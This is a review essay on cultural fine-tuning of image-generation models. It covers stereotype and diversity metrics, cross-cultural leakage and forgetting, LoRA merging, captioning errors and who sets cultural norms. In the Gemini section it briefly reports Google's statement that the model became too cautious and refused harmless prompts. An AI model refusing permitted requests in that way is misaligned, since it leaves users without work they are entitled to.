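This comes closer to the definition of a stereotype, but it doesn't give the truthful set a perfect score. Suppose traditional dress scores 1 when present and 0 when absent. Its average in real photographs of the invented city is 0.3, so each image that shows it has an excess of 0.7. The truthful set then scores 0.21, the base model 0.42 and the tuned model 0.67. These scores rank the three sets correctly, but a model that never drew traditional dress would get a perfect 0. Malakouti and colleagues partly correct for this by combining exaggeration with a measure of whether the expected elements are present.

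Their real photographs may also be more stereotyped than everyday life. They found 20 for each activity through Google and kept the five with the highest CLIPScore. Their results suggest that exaggerated images get higher scores. If so, the five they kept may be the most clichéd, which would make the generated images look less exaggerated than they are.

### Counting known stereotypes

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) started with a list of known stereotypes about nationalities, which contained 1,994 distinct attributes such as "sombrero" and "kind". Three annotators judged whether each attribute could be seen in an image, and the researchers kept the 385 that all three agreed could be seen.

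They then generated 15 images for each of 135 nationalities with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts such as "a photo of a Mexican person". Annotators saw each image with a mixture of attributes, half of them stereotypes of that nationality and half chosen at random from the others. They selected the ones they could see. The researchers compared the two halves:

stereotypical tendency = how often annotators saw the stereotypes ÷ how often they saw the random attributes

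On average, the stereotypes were about three times as likely to appear as the random attributes. For Nigerians, they were 27 times as likely. Ratios this large can be unstable because the random attributes may hardly ever appear. For Swedes and Danes, annotators saw no random attributes, so the ratio couldn't be calculated.

The measure also doesn't account for how common an attribute is in real life. "Brown" counts as a stereotype of Mexicans and Indians, so a model could score badly for drawing many people's skin colour correctly. The annotators identified with different nationalities, but all lived in the United States.

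A second test in *ViSAGe* would be especially useful after fine-tuning. Jha and colleagues compared images from a plain prompt, such as "a Bangladeshi person", with images from prompts that added a stereotype or something that contradicted it. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the plain images were more similar to the stereotyped ones than to the contradictory ones. The model also drew "a rich Bangladeshi person" much like "a poor Bangladeshi person", while rich and poor Swiss people looked clearly different. Jha and colleagues didn't test a remedy, but researchers could run the same prompts on a model before and after cultural fine-tuning. If contradicting the stereotype changed the image more after fine-tuning, the model would have become less tied to it.

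### Variety within a region

Other researchers measure whether generated images cover the range found in real ones. Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, a study from Meta, compared five image models with photographs of everyday objects from around the world. For each photograph, their software draws a sphere in a space of visual features, just large enough to reach a few of the most similar photographs. They report two figures:

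- Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. It measures realism.
- Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated image. It measures variety.

The tuned model in the invented city could have excellent precision, because correct traditional dress resembles many real photographs, but poor coverage if it rarely drew anything else. However, one image is enough to fill a sphere, no matter how rarely the model draws similar ones, so a few people in ordinary clothes could hide a strong bias towards traditional dress.

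*DIG In* mainly used GeoDE, a set of photographs that residents of six regions took of objects around them. When the prompt named a region, images from four of the five models became less realistic and less varied. Generated images of cars in Africa almost all showed boxy SUVs in rural or desert scenes, which are rare in GeoDE. Naming a country instead of a region increased coverage, a measure of variety, for most models.

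The result for Africa reversed when Hall and colleagues compared the generated images with photographs from Dollar Street, whose photographers looked especially for poor and remote places. In this comparison, naming the region made the African images look better. The same stereotype can count as a mistake or an improvement, depending on whose photographs represent Africa. A dataset like CCUB would have the same problem if used as a reference, because its contributors chose what to include.

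More varied images aren't always more accurate either. In the invented city, the base model's clothes are more varied than real ones, because a 60/40 split is more even than 30/70. *GeoDiv* (2026) includes a real example. Photographs of cars in Indonesia scored 0.49 for variety, compared with 0.85 for images from Stable Diffusion 2, 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.54 for FLUX.1. FLUX.1 came closest to the photographs' score, but its images mostly showed polished, expensive cars in wealthy neighbourhoods, while the photographs showed ordinary mid-range ones. The researchers picked this case because the scores for cars varied so much between countries, so it may not be typical.

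### What happens before and after a change

Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues at Meta (2024) also tested ways to increase variety. In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, they changed how the model generates images but not its weights. As the model removes noise, their method pushes each new image away from earlier ones. It also pulls the image towards two real photographs of the object, because pushing alone tends to produce strange shapes and colours.

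Recall measures variety as the share of real photographs that resemble something in the generated set, while precision measures realism. On GeoDE, recall rose from 0.337 to 0.493 and precision from 0.413 to 0.424. On Dollar Street, recall rose from 0.472 to 0.511 and precision from 0.428 to 0.486. So realism and variety can improve together, at least by these automatic measures.

Another of their tests weakened the influence of the region's name in the prompt, which raised precision on GeoDE to 0.459 and recall to 0.391. Giving less weight to words such as "Africa" apparently made the images look more like real photographs from the region, as we would expect if the name mainly triggers clichés.

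For comparison, Askari Hemmat and colleagues also tried textual inversion, which is closer to fine-tuning on a small dataset. It freezes the model and learns the numbers for a new "word" from a few images, in this case four photographs for each object. The table includes the region where the model did worst overall on each set of photographs.

| Compared with | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
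|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, all regions | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.337 | 0.338 |
| GeoDE, Africa | 0.273 | 0.444 | 0.395 | 0.308 |
| Dollar Street, all regions | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.472 | 0.386 |
| Dollar Street, Asia | 0.434 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.335 |

The images for Africa became much more realistic and clearly less varied. The same happened on Dollar Street, but the average on GeoDE hardly changed. This is evidence of the pattern in the dress example, although the method learned objects rather than cultures, and four photographs are far fewer than most cultural datasets contain.

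There is less direct evidence on cultural fine-tuning. The papers on CRAFT and Fanar don't measure stereotyping. Participants in the SCoFT survey ranked the tuned models' images as less stereotypical, but they compared single images, so they couldn't judge how often a marker appeared across a larger set.

None of these three projects compared how often cultural markers appear in the images with how common they are in real life. The effect on stereotyping could depend on which images a team uses and how strongly it applies the training.

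### Should models avoid cultural markers?

Researchers also disagree about what to aim for. Vasilev and colleagues object that work on bias usually treats cultural stereotypes as something to remove and aims for "a higher level of globalization". They argue that avoiding culture-specific features may carry even greater risks, because what remains is the international or Western culture that models already know best. They don't test this claim, but it's reasonable, since a model that never drew a kokoshnik would poorly serve someone illustrating a Russian folk tale.

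Many people whose cultures the models depict object instead to exoticism, which means showing a place through whatever looks most unusual to outsiders. Jha and colleagues cite a 2023 study of South Asia, led by Rida Qadri, that found harmful stereotypes and an "outsiders gaze" in generated images. In Qadri's later workshops, participants objected that every Pakistani man had a beard, a complaint that could apply even if each beard was drawn well.

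These positions apply to different prompts, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model should draw a kokoshnik correctly when asked for one, but it should hardly ever include one when asked for a woman on her way to work in Moscow. In the invented city, removing traditional dress altogether would put the model 30 points below the real share, whereas the base model was 30 points above it. A developer can therefore measure both errors on the same scale and correct one without causing the other.

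A harder disagreement is whether images should match real life. In Kiden and colleagues' workshops, evaluators from Uganda worried that stereotyped images would put off tourists. Swiss evaluators also saw stereotypes in the images of their country, but thought they matched an idealised picture that Switzerland promotes, partly to attract visitors. Both sets of images could be equally far from everyday life, but only the Ugandan evaluators thought theirs would do harm. Measures of variety miss this difference because they don't show whether a stereotype is flattering. Jha and colleagues don't think models should necessarily avoid every stereotype, and they leave that decision to developers, who know what their model is for.

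### Is a modern scene less stereotyped?

SCoFT raises the same problem. Liu and colleagues count their models' tendency to modernise scenes as a reduction in harmful stereotypes. That may well be right when the base model draws a crumbling building only because the prompt says "Nigeria". But if the tuned model makes every building new and tidy, it has replaced one uniform picture with another that people may like better.

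The training doesn't aim to match the real mix of old and new. CCUB's split between traditional and modern pictures is a sensible way to cover both, but it isn't based on a count of actual buildings or clothes. The contrastive loss also pushes the model away from the base model's images. If those images mostly show run-down buildings, the loss may push the model away from run-down buildings in general, even where they would be accurate.

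Participants may have ranked a modern scene as less stereotypical because it was more typical of their country, or because they preferred outsiders to see their country that way. The survey results fit either explanation. Researchers could ask participants separately how common such a scene is and whether they would want it to represent their country. They could also generate 100 images of ordinary streets with each model and compare the share of run-down buildings with the share in photographs taken at randomly chosen places. If the tuned model's share were less accurate than the untuned model's, but people still preferred the tuned model's images, fine-tuning would have taught the model how people prefer their country to be shown.

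## What does cultural fine-tuning make worse?

Fine-tuning a model on pictures of Korea changes weights that the model also uses to draw Norway, car parks and ancient Rome. The model can therefore get worse at drawing everything else, as well as copying training images or losing variety in its pictures of Korea. This wider damage includes forgetting, where the model loses an ability it had, and leakage, where newly learned cultural markers appear in pictures whose prompts didn't mention them, such as a Korean hanbok at a wedding in Lagos.

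### Why the changes spread

With LoRA, a layer that used to turn its input x into Wx now produces

output = Wx + BAx

At rank 8, A measures the input x along only eight directions. If x has no component along any of them, the second term, BAx, is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change the layer's output. But Korean and Nigerian weddings have a lot in common, such as formal clothes and a crowd of guests, so the input for a Nigerian wedding will usually have some component along those directions, and its output will change too. If every training picture is Korean, the loss never includes a Nigerian wedding, so training doesn't correct that change. Full fine-tuning has the same problem, and its changes aren't limited to eight directions.

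### Better at Iran, worse at the United States

Malakouti and Ghadiyaram measured the harm to other countries directly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images of Iran, applied 70% of the weight change, and tested the result on four countries. The score combines GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5:

faithfulness = [cultural fit + (6 − exaggeration) + (6 − out-of-place content)] / 3

| Weight changes applied | Iran | Turkey | China | United States |
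|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 2.64 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| Iran | 3.89 | 3.12 | 2.80 | 2.48 |
| Average of Iran and United States | 3.73 | 3.16 | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| Average of Iran, United States and China | 3.45 | 2.78 | 3.82 | 4.30 |

Iran's score rose by 0.58 points, while China's fell by 0.99 and the United States' fell by 1.44. Turkey's score rose almost as much as Iran's without any Turkish training images, presumably because some of what the model learned from the Iranian images also suits Turkey. So leakage can help a neighbouring country, although we can't tell from the score whether the generated images became more Turkish or just looked more Middle Eastern to GPT-4o.

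The base model's scores differ from those in the main comparison (Turkey scores 2.64 here and 3.30 there), so this test probably used fewer prompts, and the smaller differences may be noise. A drop of 1.44 is hard to explain as noise. However, the researchers trained the whole U-Net, and LoRA might have done less damage.

There is some evidence that cultural fine-tuning can lower a model's performance, though it comes from a model that matches images with text but doesn't generate them. *CultureCLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning this model on cultural data without LoRA lowered performance by 22.5% and 26.0% in two configurations. With LoRA at rank 4, the model improved on cultural tests and kept its general abilities.

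### Damage that an average can hide

SCoFT's kernel inception distance on general photographs rose by only about 10% (from 4.396 to 4.819, with values multiplied by 1,000), while its distance on the cultural test images fell by about a third. On the general photographs, the two simpler versions of the method scored 4.711 and 4.936.

The distance between whole sets of images can stay small even when a model gets much worse at drawing a few subjects, so this tradeoff may be less good than it looks. Liu and colleagues also don't report how their Korean model draws Nigeria, which is the kind of test the Iranian model failed.

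In *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of uneven damage. They used DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a handful of pictures of one subject, to teach ten subjects to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and 3.5. Then they had each model generate 240 images of every class in a test, such as each species of flower, and averaged the images' CLIP features into a prototype. They matched real photographs to the closest prototype. If a model had become worse at drawing a flower, photographs of that flower should match the flower's prototype less often.

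With Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on flowers fell by only 2.88 points on average, but the standard deviation was 12.21. With version 3.5, the average fell by 0.21 and the standard deviation was 10.72. Kernel inception distance between images from before and after the training stayed at 0.002 to 0.003. Laria and colleagues conclude that most flowers were unaffected and a few suffered badly. Their table describes the spread as being across the ten subjects, though, so it may mean that some of the fine-tuned models got worse at flowers and others got better. In both cases, the average says little about what happened to a particular model. (The 18.9-point loss in the paper's summary comes from a method for removing a concept, not for teaching one.)

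One tool searches for the words to which two versions of a model respond most differently. When Stable Diffusion models were trained on pictures of a dog, the words it found included "woman" and "car" for version 2.1, and "bible", "dragon" and "devil" for version 3.5. DreamBooth has a safeguard that keeps the new dog from replacing all other dogs, but it evidently doesn't protect unrelated words.

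The list for version 3.5 is weaker evidence than it seems. Images from before and after training had a similarity of 0.81 both for the words on the list and for the words the tool had rated most stable, so the training seems to have changed pictures of nearly everything by about the same amount. The changes also didn't necessarily make the pictures worse.

*Focus-N-Fix* (2025) tested for forgetting after safety training by generating four images for each of 1,632 general prompts and comparing the tuned models with the base model separately on challenges such as counting and positioning. A team with a cultural dataset could run a similar check with prompts grouped by country, to see whether the model had become worse at depicting other countries.

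### Merging modules

The simplest way to keep fine-tuning on one culture from worsening images of others is to train a separate module for each culture and load only the one that matches the prompt. With Iran's module switched off, the model depicts the United States exactly as it did before fine-tuning. But a person or program has to choose the module, and a prompt may involve two cultures or none.

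Merging the modules would avoid the choice. The usual formula is

W' = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + … , where the weights w₁, w₂, … add up to 1

*Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) points out that making the weights add up to 1 protects the original model but weakens every module. With ten cultures weighted equally, each module has a tenth of its strength. In the table above, Iran's gain shrinks from 0.58 to 0.42 and then to 0.14 as other countries are added.

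China's score recovered from 2.80 to 3.88 when the American change was added to the Iranian one, before any Chinese images were used. The American images may have counteracted the Iranian ones, or halving the Iranian change may have been enough. Testing the Iranian change alone at half strength would show which explanation is right.

Malakouti and Ghadiyaram merged the weight changes for 15 countries and tested the result on a sixteenth. An unweighted merge scored 3.57 for faithfulness, below the base model's 3.75. Weakening doesn't explain this drop, because if the changes had only weakened one another, the score should have ended up near 3.75. TIES, a merging method that keeps the largest changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, scored 3.43. Giving more influence to similar countries raised the two scores to 3.72 and 3.82 respectively, so only one of the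 four merges beat the base model.

*NP-LoRA* (2025) merges a module for a subject with one for a style. It attributes interference between them to overlap, because a few strong directions account for most of each module's effect and two modules may use the same ones. The method removes the parts of the subject's module that lie along the style's directions, and one setting controls how strictly it does this.

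But *LILAC* (2026) found that ordinary modules for several subjects merged at least as well as ones built not to overlap. Changing the modules' size or strength didn't help either. Applying the same modules layer by layer instead of merging them raised the score for preserving each subject's identity from 0.36 to 0.50.

The cultural experiments suggest that separating the weights may not be enough, because weight changes that are almost unrelated can still push the network in much the same direction. Malakouti and Ghadiyaram used the Vendi score's formula to calculate how many independent directions the changes for their 16 countries covered. In one block of the U-Net, the weight changes covered 15.83 of a possible 16 directions, but the resulting shifts in the network's internal activity covered only 2.93. Nobody in these studies applied cultural modules layer by layer, so whether LILAC's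 remedy for subjects also works for cultures is an open question.

### Protecting other cultures during training

Another remedy is to mix general images into the fine-tuning data, so that the loss also covers subjects outside the target culture, such as a Nigerian wedding. Sber's developers now mix general and cultural images in pretraining, but they haven't published a comparison with unmixed training.

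The nearest measured equivalent is Cultural Activation Preservation (CAP), from Malakouti and Ghadiyaram. While the model trains on Iran, the software also feeds it images and captions from other countries. It penalises the model if its internal activity on those images moves away from the base model's:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average relative change in activity on other countries' images

The table compares CAP with a simpler penalty that protects only the network's final output, the predicted noise. Scores are for cultural fit, from 1 to 5, averaged over Iran, Turkey, China and the United States. Each method uses the value of λ that did best overall of the three tried.

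| Training method | Iran's change only | Iran and United States | Iran, United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| No protection | 2.87 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| Output protected, λ = 1 | 3.53 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| CAP, λ = 0.1 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.85 |

CAP turned an average loss of 0.55 into a gain of 0.31. These averages don't show how much the protection worsened Iran's own results. In a separate test with eight countries, CAP also improved the scores of the countries whose changes were merged, so that effect may be small. To use CAP, the team needs images of other cultures and has to run a frozen copy of the base model during training. CAP also preserves the base model's mistakes. If the model drew Nigeria badly before, the penalty discourages any change in how it draws Nigeria, including an improvement.

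When the researchers trained only one block of the U-Net, the model depicted the target culture almost as well as when they trained the whole network. Cultural fit was 4.39 instead of 4.56, and exaggeration was slightly lower (1.88 against 2.00). The choice of block matters, since the worst one scored only 3.50 for cultural fit, barely above the base model's 3.44. A smaller change plausibly does less harm to images of other countries, but the researchers report no scores for those. Shi and colleagues, whose one-layer training left image quality intact, didn't look for damage to unrelated subjects either.

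### How cosmonauts got an American flag

Some errors arise before training starts. Sber's team used Russian queries such as "cosmonaut Gagarin" to find images for CRAFT and captioned the images in Russian, so the captions initially matched the images.

Vasilev and colleagues translated the dataset's captions into English, and "cosmonaut" often became "astronaut". On the English-language web, "astronaut" probably appears mostly beside pictures from NASA, so the base model would already have linked it to American spacesuits and flags. Training on the new Soviet photographs had to overcome that link, and the model got less training on the word "cosmonaut" than it should have. They report that this produced cosmonauts with American flags. (They write that the flags are in the dataset's photographs, but they present the case as an example of faulty output, and translating a caption can't change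 a photograph.) Similarly, pirozhki, which are small filled buns, became "pies".

The mistake could also happen in reverse. If Soviet photographs are captioned "astronaut", a prompt for an American astronaut may start to produce Soviet suits. The paper doesn't test this.

Kandinsky 5.0 handles proper names separately, but that wouldn't help with "cosmonaut", which isn't a proper name. A list of words that the translator must keep would be an easy fix. Training on the Russian captions would avoid the problem, but would require a text encoder that handles Russian well. Vasilev and colleagues didn't retrain the model with corrected captions, so it's unknown how much either fix would help.

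Machine captions can also undo careful curation. LLaVA-NeXT's rejected caption for the photograph of a kokoshnik, a Russian headdress, mentioned "historical or fantasy attire", which would have taught the image model to associate the headdress with fantasy. Projects that rely on machine captions, such as Fanar, need a way to find such mistakes.

Search ranking narrows the choice even earlier. A CCUB contributor who picked images from Google could choose only from what the search returned, and probably looked mainly at the first page or two. The query also matters, since a search for "Gagarin in an orange spacesuit" is more likely to find the most famous picture than the others.

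Bias can also return through the training loss. SCoFT's loss uses CLIP's visual layers to measure how similar two pictures are, although Liu and colleagues reject CLIPScore as a measure of culture because of CLIP's biases. The effect may be small, because they chose these layers after comparing several networks on held-out photographs, and the layers don't involve CLIP's text matching. In general, a team should check its dataset in the form the model receives, with the final English captions beside the pictures. In CRAFT, this check would have shown that Yuri Gagarin was labelled as an astronaut rather than a cosmonaut.

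### Better quality, wider gaps

Even without cultural training, improving one quality of an image model can damage another. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and the faster XL Turbo. It measured each model's consistency (whether the image matches the prompt), realism and diversity at many settings. A Pareto front is the set of results that no other result beats on both qualities being compared.

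Realism and consistency tended to improve together, while diversity usually fell. One cause is guidance, a setting (s) that exaggerates the difference a prompt makes. Consistency improved most when s was raised from 1.01 to 3, and going above 7.5 usually didn't make images any more realistic. Developers can recover some diversity by lowering s, without retraining, but they lose some consistency.

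To compare regions, the researchers generated 180 images per prompt for 27 everyday objects in six world regions and compared them with photographs from GeoDE. Newer models had smaller gaps between regions in consistency but larger gaps in realism, and their images were less diverse in every region. Stable Diffusion XL brought Africa closer to Europe and the Americas in consistency and diversity, but much of that improvement disappeared in the Turbo version. The oldest model, version 1.5, was on the Pareto front in every region.

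The good consistency results are limited evidence of cultural fidelity, because the test only checked whether the object was in the picture. An image for "a chair in Africa" passed if it contained a chair. Realism, which compares the image with photographs from the region, is a closer measure of cultural fidelity, and the gaps in realism grew.

These models are from 2022 and 2023, and none had cultural fine-tuning. But cultural projects create similar pressures when they filter for attractive photographs and let people choose the best single image. A team that reports only cultural accuracy could miss the same loss of diversity.

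### The Gemini episode and historical accuracy

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people for the time being (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The app had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024).

Gemini's image errors came from a diversity intervention, not cultural fine-tuning. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, says the company tuned the feature to show a range of people because users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan says the model also became too cautious and refused some harmless prompts, but doesn't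 explain whether the tuning changed the model's weights, the prompts or both.

In this episode, as with leakage, a change meant for some prompts also affected others. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error. They listed 756 groups of people in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, and used Wikipedia and GPT-4o to establish each group's real racial or gender make-up. They then generated pictures with DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, with and without an added diversity instruction, and used software to classify the faces.

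For DALL·E 3, the table gives two figures. The first is how many of seven racial categories each picture correctly included or left out. The second is how many more categories the picture contained than the real group did, converted from the paper's percentages. The ranges cover two diversity instructions.

| Prompt | Categories correct | Extra categories per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
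| With diversity instruction | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| With instruction and retrieved facts | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

Some of the extra categories may be mistakes by the face classifier, which would explain part of the surprisingly high figure for plain prompts. The increase after adding the instruction is harder to explain this way.

The paper's headline figure, a 181.66% increase in divergence from real diversity, needs more caution. It matches the average of two increases for DALL·E 3, 57% for race and 307% for gender, and the gender divergence was very low to begin with. For one of the instructions, the paper also lists identical gender results for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

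The remedy in the last row looks up the event on Wikipedia and uses a language model to work out who took part before the image model generates the picture. This produced more accurate pictures than plain prompts did, but it requires a search and an extra model call for each image. It should also suit cultural models, since a model trained on modern national dress could easily put those clothes in the wrong century, but Wan and colleagues didn't test it on a cultural model.

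Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on, but didn't describe a technical fix. Its later model, Imagen 4, still rewrote users' prompts when Urman and colleagues audited it. They checked for national clichés, not historical errors, so their audit can't show whether the system can now distinguish prompts that call for a range of people from those that don't.

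## Who decides which cultural features count?

Gemini generated images of Black Vikings because people at Google had decided that its pictures should show a range of people. The people who build cultural datasets make similar decisions, mostly in documents that few outsiders read, such as category lists, instructions for reviewers, scoring criteria and licences. A minor rule in one of these can matter more than the project's stated aims. For example, requiring every photograph to show a visible sign of the culture will exclude most photographs of offices.

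### What counts as Russian

Vasilev and colleagues chose the 17 categories for CRAFT, Sber AI's Russian dataset, through what they call "our own cultural analysis". Drawing on earlier writing about Russian culture, they started with language, literature, art, religion, philosophy, folk traditions and history, then added popular culture, geography and nature. They listed the most popular entities in each category. Choosing popular entities makes sense for a product, since users mostly ask for popular things, but it favours what the majority knows.

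Under the instructions for filtering images, reviewers could also keep images with elements of the cultures of "other nations and nationalities from post-Soviet countries". Reviewers could keep partly foreign scenes too, as long as something Russian appeared in them.

Vasilev and colleagues don't explain the rule about neighbours, but it has practical advantages. They wanted to cover Soviet and post-Soviet culture as well as Russian culture, and people across the Soviet Union drove the same cars and watched the same cartoons. A reviewer who had to work out whether each courtyard was in Moscow, Kyiv or Tashkent would be slow and often wrong. Good images of many entities were scarce, and a stricter rule would have left even fewer. National cultures also include borrowed figures, such as CRAFT's Baron Munchausen, a German character whom Russians know from a Soviet film.

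But the researchers call the result a dataset of the "Russian cultural code". If a photograph of an Uzbek robe passes the filter, the robe becomes part of that code. People in countries that Moscow ruled until 1991 may well see this as a new version of an old claim that their culture is Russian.

Some evidence suggests that people mind such mixing. Kiden and colleagues asked small groups from eight countries to judge Gemini's pictures of their own cultures. The group from Qazaqstan (the paper's spelling of Kazakhstan) found Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian, Chinese, Georgian and Russian features in theirs. South Korean evaluators found Chinese and Japanese elements in their pictures and considered the mixture demeaning or insensitive. A dataset that labels several peoples' belongings with one nation's name could teach a model the same mistake, although CRAFT was not involved in producing these images.

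A stricter filter that admitted only ethnic Russian things would exclude Tatars, Chechens and Yakuts, who live in Russia, from a dataset about their own country. Changing the captions would be better. If the caption says "Uzbek robe", the model can learn to draw the robe without learning that it's Russian. CRAFT's published instructions for caption writers don't ask them to name the people an object comes from. Adding that instruction would have met much of the objection, though not the part about the dataset's name.

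### Modesty as a test score

Fanar is a government project, so its developers have a public mandate that Sber lacks. Abbas and colleagues argue that users in the region expect pictures to follow local norms of modesty, so cultural alignment matters for both usefulness and safety. They say a general model may be able to draw a woman in a hijab, but its training data make it less likely to do so when the prompt gives few details.

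This argument is reasonable because a model has to depict people in some kind of clothing. If a teacher in Doha asks for a picture of a mother collecting her child from school, a general model will select the mother's clothes too, probably based on what is common in photographs on the English-language web. That selection isn't neutral, and it forces local users to write longer prompts to get pictures they can use.

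Fanar's developers apply the norm at several stages. They treat "culturally incompatible content" as a fault in training images, and their software rewrites users' prompts to enforce cultural constraints. "Clothing and modesty correctness" is one of the three criteria behind the cultural compliance score, on which Fanar 2.0 beat its base model. People also checked the benchmark's 1,000 prompts for cultural appropriateness, so few of them probably conflict with the norm.

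The term "correctness" blurs the difference between errors and real variation in dress. A misshapen ghutra is an error, but showing a woman with uncovered hair in a Doha café is not, because some women in Doha dress that way. Most of Qatar's residents are foreigners, and Qataris don't all dress alike either. In describing the benchmark, Abbas and colleagues don't specify which clothes Gemini should accept on which people. If Gemini deducts points for uncovered hair, an image model can raise its score by leaving these women out.

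People in a Muslim-majority country can also see images that always show modest dress as stereotyped. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh about pictures from four image models. Pakistani participants complained that the pictures constantly showed Muslim women in veils or headscarves, though they did not object to headscarves in pictures of religious occasions such as Eid. In the images of a political protest in Pakistan that one participant viewed, every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt with loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although Western clothes are common among Pakistani men. Residents of Qatar may see this differently, but they cannot express that through Fanar's score.

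The two sides disagree much less if the norm applies only when a prompt leaves the clothing open. Abbas and colleagues come close to this position, since they define the preferences they want to respect in terms of prompts that specify very little. However, they don't mention exempting users who specify clothing from the rewriter's constraints. The team could also score separately whether the clothes match the prompt, whether the model drew them accurately, and whether they meet the modesty norm. A school that wants the norm could use the modesty score, and other users could ignore it.

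### One person speaking for a group

Disability organisations have members, so they have a better claim than a bank or a government institute to speak for the people in the pictures. But each Community Scorer, a model that judges images on a group's behalf, was trained on one person's ratings.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* defends its use of community scorers with Steve Coyne's distinction between three roles for people who rate a model's outputs: extension, evidence and authority. The paper adopts the third, in which the rater is a delegate whom a group has authorized to speak for it. An ordinary survey treats each rater as one sample of opinion, so adding raters makes the result more reliable, but averaging a delegate's vote with the opinions of people nobody appointed wouldn't improve it.

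The strength of this argument depends on how the lead got the authority. The Kenyan vision organisation represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges, and its lead consulted over 50 people while building the library of approved photographs. That's less than 2% of the learners, though it could be enough if the 50 differed from one another. The three leads had volunteered for the role, and according to Choksi and colleagues, only two of them belonged to the disability community they represented.

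A bigger weakness is that each lead rated the images alone after the consultation, so the data don't show where other members would have rated them differently. The researchers reject a single standard for all communities because it would erase the differences between them, but the same argument applies within a community. They also attribute a weaker result for the Kenyan vision group to its more varied preferences, but one person's ratings can't show how varied a group's preferences are.

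Members of these organisations disagree, sometimes badly. Choksi and colleagues interviewed the three leads about how their organisations make decisions. After the American organisation for people with dwarfism publicly supported the Black Lives Matter movement, some members objected on social media or by email, and others filed formal complaints. The organisation put some people on probation and cut ties with a company whose products it had sold. Five years later, some of those members were only beginning to return. The lead also said that long-standing members hold informal power. They "pull extra weight", and places on the conference committee depend on "who knows who".

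None of this was about photographs. Voting on every generated image would be impractical, but the organisation could ask five other members, chosen because they are likely to disagree with the lead, to rate 50 of the images the lead has rated. If their ratings match the lead's about as closely as the lead's own ratings agree when repeated, there is a strong case for using a single rater. If their ratings split by age or type of disability, the organisation could train two scorers, since each takes only a few hours to train on one chip.

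### Is a country the right unit?

Most cultural datasets and tests sort people by country. Focus groups run by Qadri and colleagues show what this can miss. The groups included 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and eight from Bangladesh, each of whom attended two 90-minute sessions. Participants suggested prompts, the researchers turned these into a set of 120, and each participant judged the images for four or five of them.

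The images often represented all of South Asia as Indian. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought the clothes in pictures of a "South Asian family" looked Indian. A prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates a struggle over the right to use Bengali, produced Hindi text. The Indian groups raised this problem much less.

Within India, the models favoured the north, Hinduism and the upper castes. Pictures of "Indian cultural dancers" showed forms such as Bharatnatyam, but none of the folk dances of marginalised castes. One participant, an academic from the Dalit groups at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, associated the forms shown with upper castes. She said pictures of a Dalit person's daily life showed dirt and hardship, while pictures of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed an upper-caste celebration.

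Participants from an oppressed caste noticed the clichés about Dalits, but others did not. An all-Indian panel could therefore approve such images if it had no Dalit members, and small panels often won't. Suppose a group makes up a sixth of a country's population and a study recruits three raters at random, the number that CultDiff used per country. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is

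(5/6)³ = 0.58

Recruiting through universities or in English could make this worse. Even on a larger panel, averaging the scores can hide a problem that only one person notices.

The evidence on caste comes from very few people. Qadri and colleagues didn't recruit by caste or class, and they acknowledge that their participants may mostly reflect upper-class and urban groups. The models in the study are also several years old. Even so, the study is good evidence for the narrower point that people from the same country can see different faults in the same picture.

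Kiden and colleagues found similar splits when people judged Gemini's pictures of their own countries. For each country, one of the researchers and two or three other people rated 39 images. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), averaged 0.53 in the Pakistani group, 0.01 in the South Korean group and −0.06 in the Nigerian group.

Some of the disagreements had plausible explanations:

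- **Region:** One picture of a person in Switzerland showed Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and a German-speaking one gave it 1.
- **Age:** The youngest South Korean evaluator found several pictures demeaning because they repeated a narrow beauty standard, including "double eyelids". Two evaluators aged 57 didn't find the example in the paper demeaning.
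- **Diaspora:** Irish people living abroad reacted more strongly to repeated pictures of Guinness than people in Ireland did, because they connected the pictures with slights they had experienced.

Each group had only three or four people, so these explanations are guesses. In the Nigerian group, the two men liked a picture that the one woman found demeaning. She was also the only one still living in Nigeria, so her reaction could reflect her gender, where she lives or her personal taste.

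The Pakistani and Irish groups, which had the highest agreement, both consisted of women in the same age range. Agreement between raters is an unreliable sign of good data, because the easiest way to raise it is to recruit people who are alike.

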